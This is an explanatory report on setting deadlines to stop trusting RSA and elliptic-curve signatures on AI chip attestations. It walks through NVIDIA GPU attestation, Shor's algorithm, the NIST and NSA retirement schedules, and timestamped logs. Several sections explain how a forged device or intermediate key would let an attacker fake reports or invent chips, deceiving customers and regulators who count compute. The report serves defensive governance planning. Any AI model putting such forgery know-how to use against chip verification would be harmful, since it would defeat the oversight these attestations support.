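# Deadlines for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve signatures as models for ending trust in AI chip attestations

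## What an AI chip attestation is and what it means for one to stop counting

An attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, about its identity, firmware and settings. Recent AI chips, such as NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs), can produce one on request, and whoever checks it, the verifier, uses it to decide whether to trust the chip. A large quantum computer could forge the signatures on today's attestations, so verifiers will eventually have to stop accepting them, and someone will have to choose the date. Three existing efforts could serve as models for that choice. Browser makers have already withdrawn trust from certificates that used an older algorithm, SHA-1. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to retire the same signature algorithms that today's attestations use, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has a schedule for doing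 so in US national security systems, but neither plan has been completed.

Cloud customers and model providers now use chip attestations mostly to decide whether to send a secret to a rented machine. For example, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the exact software image to be registered before production keys are released. Under AI governance proposals, a regulator or a foreign government would use these signed reports to check a chip's identity and settings without having to take the owner's word.

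### Signatures, certificates and chains of trust

A digital signature scheme uses a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one bit of the message has changed. In practice, the signer first runs the message through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and then signs the fingerprint.

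A valid signature proves that the holder of some private key signed, but not who that holder is. Certificates link keys to their owners. A certificate is a small file that contains a public key, a description of its owner, and the signature of an authority that vouches for the link between them. The authority's own key needs a certificate too, so certificates form a chain. The chain ends at a root certificate, which the maker signs with its own key and which the verifier accepts because it already has a trusted copy. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a chain of trust as the process of checking each step from the end unit back to an authority that one can trust inherently. Anyone who obtains an authority's private key can sign a certificate for any key and any claimed owner, and the verifier will see nothing wrong.

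### One GPU attestation, step by step

The most detailed public account of the process is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper from the MLSys 2026 conference. It is partly a reconstruction from patents, talks and open driver code, since NVIDIA keeps the firmware on the GPU itself proprietary. During manufacture NVIDIA burns a unique device key into the fuses of each GPU and issues a device identity certificate for it. The device key does not sign reports directly. When the GPU starts, it mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and the device key signs a certificate for that. (An earlier version of the study, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, has the GPU derive this key from measurements of its security fuses; the chain of certificates is the same in both.)

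An attestation then runs roughly as follows.

1. The verifier picks a random number, the nonce, and sends it to the GPU as a challenge. The GPU must include it in the signed report. As D'Onghia and Lioy (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, explain, the nonce prevents an attacker from sending back an old report that dates from before the machine's corruption.
2. The verifier collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU: the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The driver supplies the two intermediate certificates, for the "provisioner" and the chip model, and the root.
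3. The verifier replaces the root certificate from the driver with its own local copy, since a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root. It then checks the signatures from the device identity certificate up to the root.
4. The verifier asks NVIDIA's online status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate in the chain.
5. The GPU returns its report, signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
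6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for that driver version and that version of the start-up firmware. These come in manifests with signatures and certificate chains of their own. If any record differs from the allowed values, the GPU fails.

The verifier can be a program on the customer's own virtual machine or NVIDIA's cloud service, which, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, returns a signed token that other software can rely on. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports loading a modified kernel driver and still passing the check. A reply explains that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that the attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. A customer who wants to verify the driver needs a separate attestation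 from the CPU side.

Under this procedure, an old chip's attestation does not lapse on its own. Intel (2026), in the documentation of a service that combines CPU and GPU attestations, gives a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs. The certificates for the reference measurements expire in late 2027, but the GPU's own certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. Trust in such a chip ends when NVIDIA revokes a certificate or when a verifier changes its rules. Changing the rules is hard for a customer who sees only the result. The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items for each GPU, including the nonce match, the certificate status and the hardware model, but not the algorithm behind the chip's signature. The customer could refuse a hardware model, but to refuse an algorithm they would need access to the underlying certificates or a change to the service.

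### What Shor's algorithm does to RSA and elliptic curves

RSA and elliptic-curve signatures are safe today because nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public key on an ordinary computer. Shor's algorithm, discovered in 1994, can compute that key efficiently on a quantum computer.

An RSA public key contains a number *n*, the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who knows the primes can compute the private key. To find them, Shor's algorithm takes a number *a* and finds the smallest positive *r* for which *a*^*r* leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*. If *r* is even, *n* divides the product (*a*^(*r*/2) − 1)(*a*^(*r*/2) + 1), and unless *a* was an unlucky choice, each bracket shares a factor with *n*. For example, if *n* = 15 and *a* = 7, the powers of 7 leave remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, so *r* = 4. The brackets are then 48, which shares the factor 3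 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. Only finding *r* requires a quantum computer, because ordinary computers can't do it in practice when *n* has hundreds of digits.

In an elliptic-curve scheme such as ECDSA, the public key is a point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a published point on the curve and *d* is the private key. The function *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xG* + *yQ* keeps the same value when *x* rises by *d* and *y* falls by 1, because this adds *dG* and subtracts *Q*, which are the same point. The function therefore has a period of (*d*, −1), which Shor's method finds, revealing the private key.

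In both cases the attacker starts from a public key, which anyone can read in the certificate. The attacker does not need to touch the chip, so the fuses that protect the device key from physical extraction do not prevent the attack. The public keys higher in the certificate chain are no harder to get. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* page, which covers some of its network switch hardware, offers root and intermediate certificates for download. But nobody is known to have built a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), one large and reliable enough to run the algorithm on keys of the size now used.

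Quantum computers weaken hash functions much less than they weaken RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. The best general quantum attack, Grover's search algorithm, roughly halves a hash's security level against attempts to find an input that matches a given fingerprint. D'Onghia and Lioy therefore recommend longer hashes such as SHA-384 or SHA-512. Because the measurements in a report are hashes, they can remain useful after the signature over them can no longer be trusted.

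### Forging one chip's reports and inventing chips

The damage a recovered key does depends on where the key sits in the chain. An attacker who recovers the device key of one GPU can generate a new attestation key, sign a certificate for it, and answer any challenge with any measurements, from a computer that contains no such GPU. The nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker can sign a new nonce as easily as the chip can. Recovering only the attestation key gives the attacker somewhat less, since the verifier also checks that the firmware identifier in that key's certificate matches the report. Even the device key only lets the attacker impersonate one chip. Each further chip requires another run of the quantum computer, NVIDIA can revoke the one certificate, and a verifier might notice the same chip identity in two places at once.

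An attacker who recovers the key of an intermediate certificate can invent chips that NVIDIA never manufactured. That key signs the device identity certificates, so the attacker can choose a device key for each fake chip and give it a valid certificate. Recovering this one key is enough to create any number of fake chips. A customer's "GPU" may then be only software that copies the customer's data, and a regulator who counts chips cannot rely on the count.

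The remedy also affects many more chips, because revoking the intermediate certificate invalidates the attestations of every genuine chip below it. NVIDIA's documentation for its switch trays describes facility-level certificate authorities that certify devices directly. If its GPUs follow a similar pattern, one revocation could cut off a large share of a factory's output. A less disruptive defence would be for the status service to answer "unknown" for a certificate that NVIDIA never issued, and for the verifier to treat that answer as a failure. But status responses are also signed, so an attacker who can forge those signatures and controls the network can forge a response saying the certificate is valid. If the attacker recovers the root key, no higher authority can revoke the root certificate, and every verifier has to replace its local copy.

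New chips with a post-quantum signature, one designed to resist quantum attack, therefore do not solve the problem alone. If such a chip's certificate still leads back through an elliptic-curve intermediate to an elliptic-curve root, an attacker can forge the certificates above it without breaking the chip's own key. A date for ending trust has to cover the whole chain and the signatures on the reference measurements and status responses.

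### Three events that "stop counting" can mean

People who talk about ending trust in an algorithm may have any of three events in mind, and each can have its own date.

The *issuance stop* is the date after which the maker produces no new devices or certificates with the old algorithm. It limits how many chips will depend on that algorithm, but it doesn't change the chips already in data centres, which are hard to fix. *Mapping Quantum Threats* (2025), an inventory of systems that depend on vulnerable cryptography, describes firmware and hardware root keys as difficult or impossible to replace in many systems.

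The *cut-off date* is the date after which verifiers refuse new reports signed with the old algorithm. This is the painful date because it applies to genuine chips that work perfectly. They can still compute, but they can no longer prove remotely what they are. The cut-off is useful only if it falls before an attacker has a CRQC, because from then on a correct answer to a fresh challenge could come from either the chip or the attacker.

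Finally, people may stop relying on *stored reports*. An auditor in 2036 might consult old attestations to learn which firmware a cluster ran in 2029. The signatures will still pass the mathematical check, but a cut-off for new reports does not settle whether passing still shows that a report is genuine. D'Onghia and Lioy warn that attackers can harvest signatures now and attack them retroactively once large quantum computers exist. That is a serious concern for archives and for certificates that never expire. It matters much less for a live check that ended years earlier. If a customer released a secret in 2029 after a sound attestation, a forgery in 2036 cannot change what answered the challenge.

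### Why the date inside a report is not enough

A rule that accepts stored reports from before the cut-off and rejects the rest works only if there is evidence of the date outside the report. An attacker who recovers a device key in 2036 can sign a new report dated 2029, and it will pass the same tests as a real report from 2029. A date in a certificate doesn't help if the attacker can forge the certificate too. The old nonce doesn't prove the date to an outsider either, because the outsider has only the verifier's word for when the verifier chose it.

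A record that somebody else made at the time, using an algorithm that is still secure, helps an auditor judge an old report. In the simplest version, the verifier sends a hash of the report to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both with a post-quantum signature. Years later, the auditor hashes the stored report again. If the hashes match, those exact bytes existed by the stated time. If nobody could have recovered the device key by then, the old signature is still good evidence, because only the chip could have made it. To show that the report was also made after a certain moment, the verifier would have to build the nonce from something nobody could have known before then, such as a random number that an independent service published just before the challenge.

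A log does this for many reports at once. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) describes one for industrial controllers, which often stay in service for decades. The system hashes reports in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains (a Merkle tree). At intervals, it uses ML-DSA or SLH-DSA, two post-quantum schemes, to sign a checkpoint containing that value and the hash of the previous checkpoint, so that nobody can alter an earlier entry without detection. On a small testbed of Raspberry Pi computers, signing checkpoints instead of putting an ML-DSA signature on every report cut the logging controller's overhead by a factor of 90, and by 878 when the system also had to write its records to durable storage. These figures may not carry over to GPUs, but they suggest that overhead is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

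A signed checkpoint proves the order of reports but not their calendar dates, which still depend on trusting the log's clock or an outside witness. The log operator could also show different histories to different people, who would discover this only by comparing checkpoints. Das and colleagues point out that a log shows that a record is in the history, but not which device produced it. Their reports lack individual public-key signatures, so they had to add a separate mechanism to identify the device. A GPU report already has its own public-key signature, which keeps its value if the report is logged early enough.

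The log's own signatures need a safe algorithm from the start. *Mapping Quantum Threats* notes that forged signatures on the public logs of web certificates would allow fraudulent proofs of inclusion. Each entry should cover the certificate chain, the revocation responses and the reference manifests as well as the report, since the auditor will need them all and their signatures could also become forgeable. An operator who wants to use today's attestations as evidence in the 2030s has to start logging while the old keys are still safe, because a later timestamp cannot distinguish real reports from forged ones.

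## NIST's plan to deprecate and disallow, and how its earlier deadlines held

NIST sets cryptographic standards for US federal agencies, and many companies follow them by choice. Its plan for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve signatures is report IR 8547, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. The draft came out in November 2024 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) and the final version on 27 October 2026 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), so most existing guides to the plan describe the draft.

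After 2030 NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable algorithms, which means that agencies may keep using them at some risk, and after 2035 it will disallow them. The 2035 deadline comes from National Security Memorandum 10, a 2022 presidential directive that gives federal systems until then to remove as much of the quantum threat as they reasonably can. It is a policy target and is not based on a forecast of when a CRQC will exist. A separate executive order requires the most sensitive federal systems to use post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026).

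A second document, SP 800-131A, sets detailed rules for which algorithms and key lengths agencies may use. NIST published the second revision, Barker and Roginsky (2019), *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, in March 2019, and a draft of the third, Barker and Roginsky (2024), under the same title in October 2024. The third revision was still a draft in mid-2026, according to Encryption Consulting's *NIST IR 8547 and SP 800-131A*, so the 2019 text remained in force. The post-quantum plan is final, but NIST has not yet written its dates into the rules that products must meet. It intends to do so by revising SP 800-131A.

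### Which keys the 2030 date covers

NIST measures an algorithm's resistance to ordinary computers in bits of security strength, where *s* bits means that breaking the algorithm takes about 2^*s* operations. For elliptic curves, the strength is half the length of the private key, so the common curves P-256 and P-384 have 128 and 192 bits. RSA needs much longer keys for the same strength. A 2048-bit RSA key provides 112 bits, and a 3072-bit key provides 128.

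The 2024 draft treated signatures differently depending on their strength:

| Algorithm | Strength | Typical keys | Schedule in the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 112 bits | P-224 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| ECDSA | 128 bits or more | P-256, P-384 | Disallowed after 2035 |
| EdDSA | 128 bits or more | Ed25519 | Disallowed after 2035 |
| RSA | 112 bits | RSA-2048 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
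| RSA | 128 bits or more | RSA-3072 | Disallowed after 2035 |

NIST's 112-bit rows cover security strengths from 112 bits to just below 128, so they include a 2,500-bit RSA key. Under this table, a chip with a P-256 or P-384 key would have avoided deprecation in 2030, and its signatures would have remained fully acceptable through 31 December 2035, after which they would have been disallowed.

The draft's 2030 deprecation date applied only to keys with 112-bit security, but many summaries got this wrong. NAESB, a standards body for the North American energy industry, copied the table row by row but wrote above it that ECDSA as a whole was due for deprecation by 2030. Encryption Consulting listed P-256 among the 112-bit algorithms. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2026), a set of NIST slides from March 2026, made the mistake easy to make. The slides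 correctly rated P-256 at 128 bits, but summarised the timeline as deprecation after 2030 and disallowance after 2035 without mentioning that the first date applied only to weaker keys.

The separate 2030 date for 112-bit keys was left over from an older plan to raise the minimum strength to 128 bits, and had little to do with quantum computers. Shor's algorithm breaks P-384 as well as RSA-2048, and a key's strength against ordinary computers is a poor guide to how long it would resist a quantum one. *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, 2024; the number in the title is a slip) announced the draft on a public mailing list, and Mike Gardiner replied the same day. He found it strange that an algorithm could be fully acceptable a few months before it was disallowed, and wondered why NIST did not deprecate all the affected algorithms in 2030 or 2033.

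In the final version NIST did roughly that. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST now deprecates RSA and elliptic curves "at all approved key sizes" after 2030. News coverage agrees. Cybersecurity360's *Crittografia post-quantistica, il NIST fissa le scadenze per la migrazione* (2026), for example, lists RSA, ECDSA and EdDSA as deprecated from 2031. Such general statements are weaker evidence than Ivezic's report, which addresses key sizes directly, because people also made them about the draft, when they were false. The common claim is therefore right about the final version, though it was wrong about the draft, and a chip's P-384 key will now be deprecated after 2030 like the others.

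### What each status would mean for a chip attestation

NIST applies its terms to operations, and it treats signing separately from checking a signature. A chip signs a new report each time a verifier challenges it, so if a chip made in 2028 answers a challenge in 2036, the 2036 rules apply to that signature. NIST's definitions don't exempt older devices.

From 2031 to 2035, when ECDSA is *deprecated*, the chip may still sign reports. Under the 2024 draft of SP 800-131A, checking a signature remains fully acceptable while signing is only deprecated, so a verifier could still accept the report, but the "data owner" must examine the risk and decide whether to continue. Leaving the decision to the data owner works well when a cloud customer sends model weights to a rented GPU, because the customer who decides whether to trust the attestation also suffers the loss if it is forged. It works badly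 when a regulator uses attestations to check on a company. The company owns the data and the chips, so it would get to decide whether the old algorithm is good enough, while the regulator bears the risk of a forged report. A rule for regulatory attestations would have to give that decision to the verifier.

Once ECDSA is *disallowed*, NIST's standards no longer permit the chip to sign reports with it for any purpose. Regenscheid explained, on the mailing list where Moody announced the draft, that one must then assume the scheme is open to forgery. Under that assumption, an attestation signed with ECDSA would prove nothing about the chip, even if no quantum computer existed yet. The date of disallowance is therefore a cut-off for live checks.

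Regenscheid also said that the 2035 date does not apply to hybrid schemes, which combine an old algorithm with an approved post-quantum one, as long as the combination stays secure even if the old algorithm is broken. A chip that signed every report with both ECDSA and ML-DSA could stay in use after 2035. The verifier must check both signatures and reject the report if either fails. The exemption helps chip makers who don't yet trust new ML-DSA implementations, but it doesn't help chips that have only an ECDSA key.

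*Legacy use* lets an auditor check the signature on a stored report after disallowance. But in the 2024 draft of SP 800-131A, Barker and Roginsky write that applications should by default give such data no more credit than unprotected data. They particularly worry that someone will authorise something because a weak signature passed the check, and they recommend treating the signature as invalid whatever the result. They allow one possible exception, when other evidence, such as local log files, shows that the signature dates from before the change of status and that nobody has altered it since. Even then, how far to trust it depends on how well the logs were protected. A 2029 attestation would thus count in 2036 only if someone had logged or timestamped it before the change of status.

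The first edition of SP 800-131A, *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2011), gave milder advice. It told users to accept that an attacker might be able to forge old signatures, and suggested keeping signed data in secure storage or adding a timestamp and a second signature. It did not tell applications to treat old signatures as invalid by default.

The same rule affects certificates, which a maker signs once, at manufacture. Suppose a firmware update gave a chip a new ML-DSA key for its reports, but the certificate for that key still chained back to an ECDSA signature from 2028. After 2035 the verifier could check the ECDSA signature only as legacy use. Without a reliable record showing when it was made, the verifier would have to treat it as invalid, and the whole chain would fail even though the report had an ML-DSA signature.

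### The advice to wait for a quantum computer

In Section 3.1.2 of the 2024 draft, Moody and colleagues are much more lenient about authentication. An attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, so long-lived secrets need new algorithms early, but a login or an identity check only has to be secure when it happens. They conclude that authentication systems may keep using quantum-vulnerable algorithms until a quantum computer can break them, and that operators will then have to disable those algorithms. A live attestation is an identity check, so this advice would let verifiers accept today's chips until such a computer exists.

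The reasoning is sound if verifiers learn about the machine in time, but they may not. An intelligence agency that built the first CRQC would have good reason to hide it, because the machine loses much of its value once targets change their algorithms. The attacks would also be hard to notice. A duplicate chip identity would reveal a forgery only to a verifier who checked for duplicates, and an attacker could avoid creating one by impersonating a chip that was switched off. If the agency kept its secret for three years, verifiers who followed section 3.1.2 would accept forgeries throughout that time, believing they were following the guidance.

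Even a public announcement would leave verifiers in trouble, because migration is slow. Moody and colleagues note that post-quantum authentication requires upgrades on both sides of the check and in the certificate system behind it, that it may require new hardware, and that past migrations took more than a decade. They use a rule called Mosca's theorem, which says an organisation must start migrating before *X* + *Y* exceeds *Z*, where *X* is the number of years data must stay secure, *Y* is the number of years the migration takes, and *Z* is the number of years until a CRQC. For a live attestation *X* is close to zero, so *Y* only has to be smaller than *Z*. Suppose a data-centre owner needs seven years to replace its chips and expects a CRQC in nine. On that forecast, it can wait two more years. But if someone builds the machine in six years and hides it for three, the owner is already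 too late, even though it predicted the public date correctly.

The draft's section on software signing has stricter advice that fits AI chips better. Moody and colleagues say designers should make a device require post-quantum signatures from the start if it can't change how it checks software signatures after manufacture and might still be in use when a CRQC arrives. A device key in a chip's fuses raises a similar problem, except that the chip uses the key to sign rather than to check signatures, and nobody can replace it later. Waiting to switch is reasonable only for a fleet whose chips already have a post-quantum key they can switch to.

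There is still a case for waiting, because a fixed date stops genuine chips from attesting even if nobody can forge their attestations. If the first CRQC arrives in 2045, most of that loss will have been unnecessary. An early machine might also be slow and expensive to run, and its owner would probably use it to read diplomatic traffic rather than to impersonate a rented GPU. A secret machine is a small risk for an ordinary commercial check, but a much larger one for attestations between rival governments, because the first organisation to own a CRQC could well be one of the parties under inspection. Verifiers in that position can't rely on section 3.1.2 and need a date that doesn't depend on news of a breakthrough.

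NIST stresses urgency more in the final version of IR 8547 than in the draft. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026), NIST intends the years from 2030 to 2035 for lower-risk systems with old equipment, and writes that the new deadlines "leave little margin". NIST says earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years from the first standard to full use. The first post-quantum standards date from August 2024, so the 2035 deadline allows a little over 11 years.

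Bringing the deadline forward might be difficult. In comments to the mailing list, Mike Ounsworth wrote that NIST had given itself no way to move the dates up if quantum research went faster than expected. He also objected that the draft made encryption sound like the only urgent problem, and asked NIST to mention the "eventual forgery of long-lived signed data" too. The draft did allow NIST to set earlier dates in its guidance for particular uses, such as federal identity cards and secure web connections. But NIST expected to give priority there to key exchange, which protects secrets from later decryption, and its examples did not include chip attestation.

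### Whom the rules bind and how NIST enforces them

SP 800-131A is guidance for federal agencies on protecting sensitive but unclassified information. It does not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of them approve, and the NSA has its own schedule for those systems, CNSA 2.0. Everyone else may follow SP 800-131A voluntarily. IR 8547, a report describing NIST's approach, has even less formal force. NIST's dates therefore don't oblige a private cloud customer, a chip maker or a foreign regulator to refuse an ECDSA attestation in 2036.

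NIST influences companies mainly through purchasing. With the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, it runs the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software in a product that performs its cryptography. A vendor sends its module to one of more than 20 accredited laboratories for testing against a standard called FIPS 140-3, and federal agencies use the results in deciding what to buy. Each algorithm is tested separately. By March 2026, according to Regenscheid, the program had validated 81 implementations of ML-DSA and 33 of SLH-DSA, so products with post-quantum signatures can already pass this part of the process. When NIST disallows a signature algorithm, vendors can no longer present it as approved, and those who want federal customers have to offer another.

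This puts much more pressure on whoever makes the signing module than on whoever checks the signatures. In 2011, Barker and Roginsky warned that the laboratories may not test some of NIST's requirements, and that the people who install and configure the products are responsible for those. Whether a verifier accepts a report from an old chip probably depends on this kind of configuration. Validation could therefore work as an issuance stop, keeping new ECDSA-only chips out of federal purchases without making anyone reject the chips already in use. A cut-off date would need another enforcer, such as the agency that runs the verifier or the chip maker's attestation service.

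### How earlier deadlines held

NIST has set deadlines like this before and later moved them, according to its own documents. In 2005 it announced that it would raise the minimum strength for federal cryptography from 80 to 112 bits by the end of 2010. The change affected 1024-bit RSA keys, signatures that used the SHA-1 hash function, and two-key Triple DES, which applies the older DES cipher three times with two keys. Research at the time suggested that someone would have broken 1024-bit RSA by 2010 or come close.

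In January 2011, just after the deadline had passed, NIST published new dates that allowed 1024-bit RSA for another three years as a deprecated algorithm. Barker and Roginsky explained in an appendix that factoring had advanced more slowly than expected. Researchers did not factor a 768-bit RSA number until December 2009, after six months of computation on sophisticated equipment, and they judged a 1024-bit number to be a thousand times harder. NIST concluded that 1024-bit keys were likely to resist factoring for another six or seven years. It also granted the extension because some widely used protocols still required 1024-bit keys.

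NIST gave SHA-1 signatures the same extension, but warned against using SHA-1 as far as possible when signing certificates, where the risk was highest. It has been slower to end other uses of SHA-1. In its 2024 draft of SP 800-131A, NIST proposes to wait until after 2030 to disallow SHA-1 for all new protection.

NIST allowed two-key Triple DES for five more years, on the condition that users encrypt no more than 2^20 blocks (about a million) with any one key. The best known attack takes about 2^(120 − *n*) operations if the attacker has 2^*n* blocks of data in both plain and encrypted form, so the limit kept the strength at 120 − 20 = 100 bits, well above the nominal 80. A verifier could extend trust in old chips under a similar condition, such as accepting their attestations only for low-value secrets.

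| What NIST ended | Original end date | Revised end date | Slippage in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing with 1024-bit RSA keys | End of 2010 | End of 2013 | 3 |
| Signing with SHA-1 | End of 2010 | End of 2013 | 3 |
| Encryption with two-key Triple DES | End of 2010 | End of 2015 | 5 |
| Encryption with SKIPJACK | End of 2010 | End of 2010 | 0 |
| Encryption with three-key Triple DES | End of 2030 | End of 2023 | −7 |
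| Signing with 112-bit RSA and ECDSA keys | End of 2030 | End of 2035 (still ahead) | 5 |

The original dates for SHA-1, SKIPJACK and both forms of Triple DES come from applying NIST's general plan to each algorithm's strength. All the dates are from NIST's rules, and users may have stopped earlier or later. The 2024 draft of SP 800-131A lists 1024-bit RSA signing and both forms of Triple DES encryption as disallowed, so NIST kept to the revised dates that have already passed.

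SKIPJACK, an 80-bit cipher from a government key-escrow standard, is the only algorithm in the table that ended on its original date. NIST gave no reason for treating it differently, but it could hardly have cited widely used protocols that depended on SKIPJACK. Three-key Triple DES ended earlier than planned. In 2011 NIST considered it acceptable and assessed its strength at 112 bits, which would have allowed its use until the end of 2030, but NIST disallowed it from 2024. So NIST can bring a date forward by revising its rules, despite Ounsworth's complaint.

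The most recent delay is part of the post-quantum plan. For years NIST had planned to disallow 112-bit RSA and ECDSA signatures from 1 January 2031, but in its 2024 drafts it chose to deprecate them then and disallow them five years later. Barker and Roginsky explain that the old plan would have forced users to migrate twice, first to stronger keys of the same type and then to post-quantum algorithms. They add that 112-bit keys do not appear to be in imminent danger. This is a sensible trade for chip makers, who would otherwise have to design one generation of hardware around RSA-3072 or P-256 and the next around ML-DSA. Barker and Roginsky still advise prudent users to consider moving to 128 bits by the original date, and say that NIST will require the move if attacks on 112-bit keys become practical.

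This is a short record from a single agency, but it suggests that NIST will face pressure to postpone the 2035 date if many AI chips with fixed ECDSA keys are still in use. NIST extended the 2010 deadline partly because products still needed the old keys, and that argument would be stronger for chips whose keys nobody can replace. NIST's technical argument for the extension would be harder to repeat. In 2010 it could cite a published factoring record and estimate how far attackers were from factoring 1024-bit numbers. By 2034 published results may again suggest that there is time to spare, but they will not show what a secret programme has achieved.

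## Deadlines set for government buyers: CNSA 2.0 and the 2026 executive order

NIST's dates affect private companies mainly through what federal agencies buy. The NSA and the White House have set explicit deadlines for these purchases, which they can do without any authority over the sellers. A chip maker can keep selling ECDSA-only chips to everyone else, but it loses the government, a large customer.

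Sellers are affected well before the deadline. Ivezic, in *The 2027 Procurement Gate* (2026), estimates that a defence purchase takes 18 to 36 months from the first requirements to delivery, so an office that wants a compliant system in 2027 has to specify the algorithms in about 2025. The main contractor then passes the requirement down to its suppliers, since a single component without the right algorithms could disqualify the whole bid. Ivezic also cites an analysis from early 2024 which found that cryptographic modules took an average of 579 days from submission to certificate. At that pace, a vendor who wanted a certificate by 1 January 2027 had to submit the module by about 1 June 2025. These lead times may be too high, because Ivezic runs a consultancy that sells help with the migration and NIST is under orders to speed up testing.

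### The CNSA 2.0 schedule

CNSA 2.0 applies to national security systems, which the NSA described in its 2022 announcement as networks that hold classified information or are otherwise essential to military and intelligence work.

CNSA 2.0 lets owners of these systems use ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, to sign anything, but LMS and XMSS only to sign firmware and software. The NSA does not approve SLH-DSA for any use, although NIST has standardised it. A chip's attestation report would therefore need an ML-DSA-87 signature. LMS and XMSS would suit reports badly even if the NSA allowed them, because a chip has to sign a new report whenever a verifier requests one, and each LMS or XMSS key can make only a limited number of signatures. The signer must also keep track of which parts of the key it has used.

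Entrust's *NSA announces new Post-Quantum resistant algorithm Suite 2.0 and Transition Timetable* (2022) reproduces the deadlines the NSA set that year for different types of product. Software and firmware signing had to prefer the new algorithms by 2025 and use them exclusively by 2030. Web browsers, servers and cloud services also had to prefer them by 2025, but had until 2033 to stop using the old ones. An AI chip in a cloud would have had two deadlines, 2030 for its firmware and arguably 2033 for its attestation reports.

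The NSA explains its requirements in a list of questions and answers. The April 2024 edition still had the separate dates for firmware, which Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes. In the December edition, NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), the dates by product type are gone. A general schedule replaces them, taken from CNSSP 15, the policy that makes the algorithms compulsory:

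- From 1 January 2027, everything new that agencies acquire for national security systems must comply with CNSA 2.0.
- By 31 December 2030, agencies must phase out equipment and services that cannot support CNSA 2.0.
- By 31 December 2031, they must actually use the CNSA 2.0 algorithms.

Each date applies "unless otherwise noted", and the NSA still gives 2035 as the year by which all national security systems should resist quantum attack. For cloud services, the general schedule moves the end of the old algorithms from 2033 to 2031. When NIST has changed its own dates, it has mostly made them later.

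An accelerator whose only device key is an ECDSA key cannot support CNSA 2.0, so it must be phased out by the end of 2030. One that also has an ML-DSA-87 key can stay in use and may sign with its ECDSA key until the end of 2031. The 2027 date resembles an issuance stop, except that the maker may continue to produce old chips for other customers. The 2031 date is closer to a cut-off. The NSA tells owners to configure their systems to prefer the new algorithms and later, "as products mature", to accept only those. A verifier that accepts only the new algorithms would refuse an ECDSA report.

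None of these dates depends on a forecast of when a CRQC will exist. The NSA writes that it does not know when that will happen and that experts disagree widely. It is acting now because national security systems often stay in service for decades, and their data needs protection for decades after that. This policy rules out the delay that NIST's 2024 draft allowed for authentication.

### Waivers and products with existing approval

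Owners must upgrade equipment already in use unless they obtain a waiver, and the NSA warns that some will have to replace hardware. It also advises them to buy equipment with enough spare memory and processing power to run the new algorithms later. This advice is more useful for a network router than for a chip whose maker fixed the device key and its certificate at the factory.

A waiver under CNSSP 15 only postpones compliance, and the NSA can cancel it, as it has before. The policy's 2024 revision revoked the waivers from the previous eight years, which forced the owners of several systems to modernise. Systems that did not meet even the requirements of the older suite, CNSA 1.0, then had six months to comply with CNSA 2.0 or 90 days to ask for a new waiver.

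The exception for validated products is more generous. Commercial security products for national security systems need validation from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which has laboratories test each product against a "protection profile", a list of requirements for that type of product. A system that is already validated keeps its approval until the validation expires. The NSA wrote this in December 2024 about systems "currently validated", so it is unclear whether the exception would cover a system validated in 2027.

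NIAP has since set dates for its own part of the process, according to *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027* by atsec, a company that tests products for NIAP. During 2027, a product can enter evaluation if it meets CNSA 1.0, which includes ECDSA with P-384 keys. From 1 January 2028, NIAP will accept a product only if all its cryptographic functions comply with CNSA 2.0. From 1 January 2029, it will stop adding non-compliant products to its list, even if their evaluation began before 2028. It will also archive the non-compliant products already on the list, but it has not set a date for that.

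A product with a P-384 key could therefore enter evaluation in late 2027 and join the approved list in 2028, a year or more after agencies were supposed to stop buying such products. The two rules are compatible because the NSA allows protection profiles to make exceptions to the 2027 date. In practice, that date will probably be less strict than it appears, and NIAP's cutoff dates for evaluation and listing may do more to keep old products out.

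The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets agencies protect classified data with combinations of commercial products from an approved list. When the NSA moves a product from that list to its *Archived Components List*, no new installation may use it, and existing customers have two years from the removal date to replace it. A chip maker's attestation service could treat a chip model the same way: it could immediately stop enrolling machines that use the model but continue to accept those already enrolled for a fixed period.

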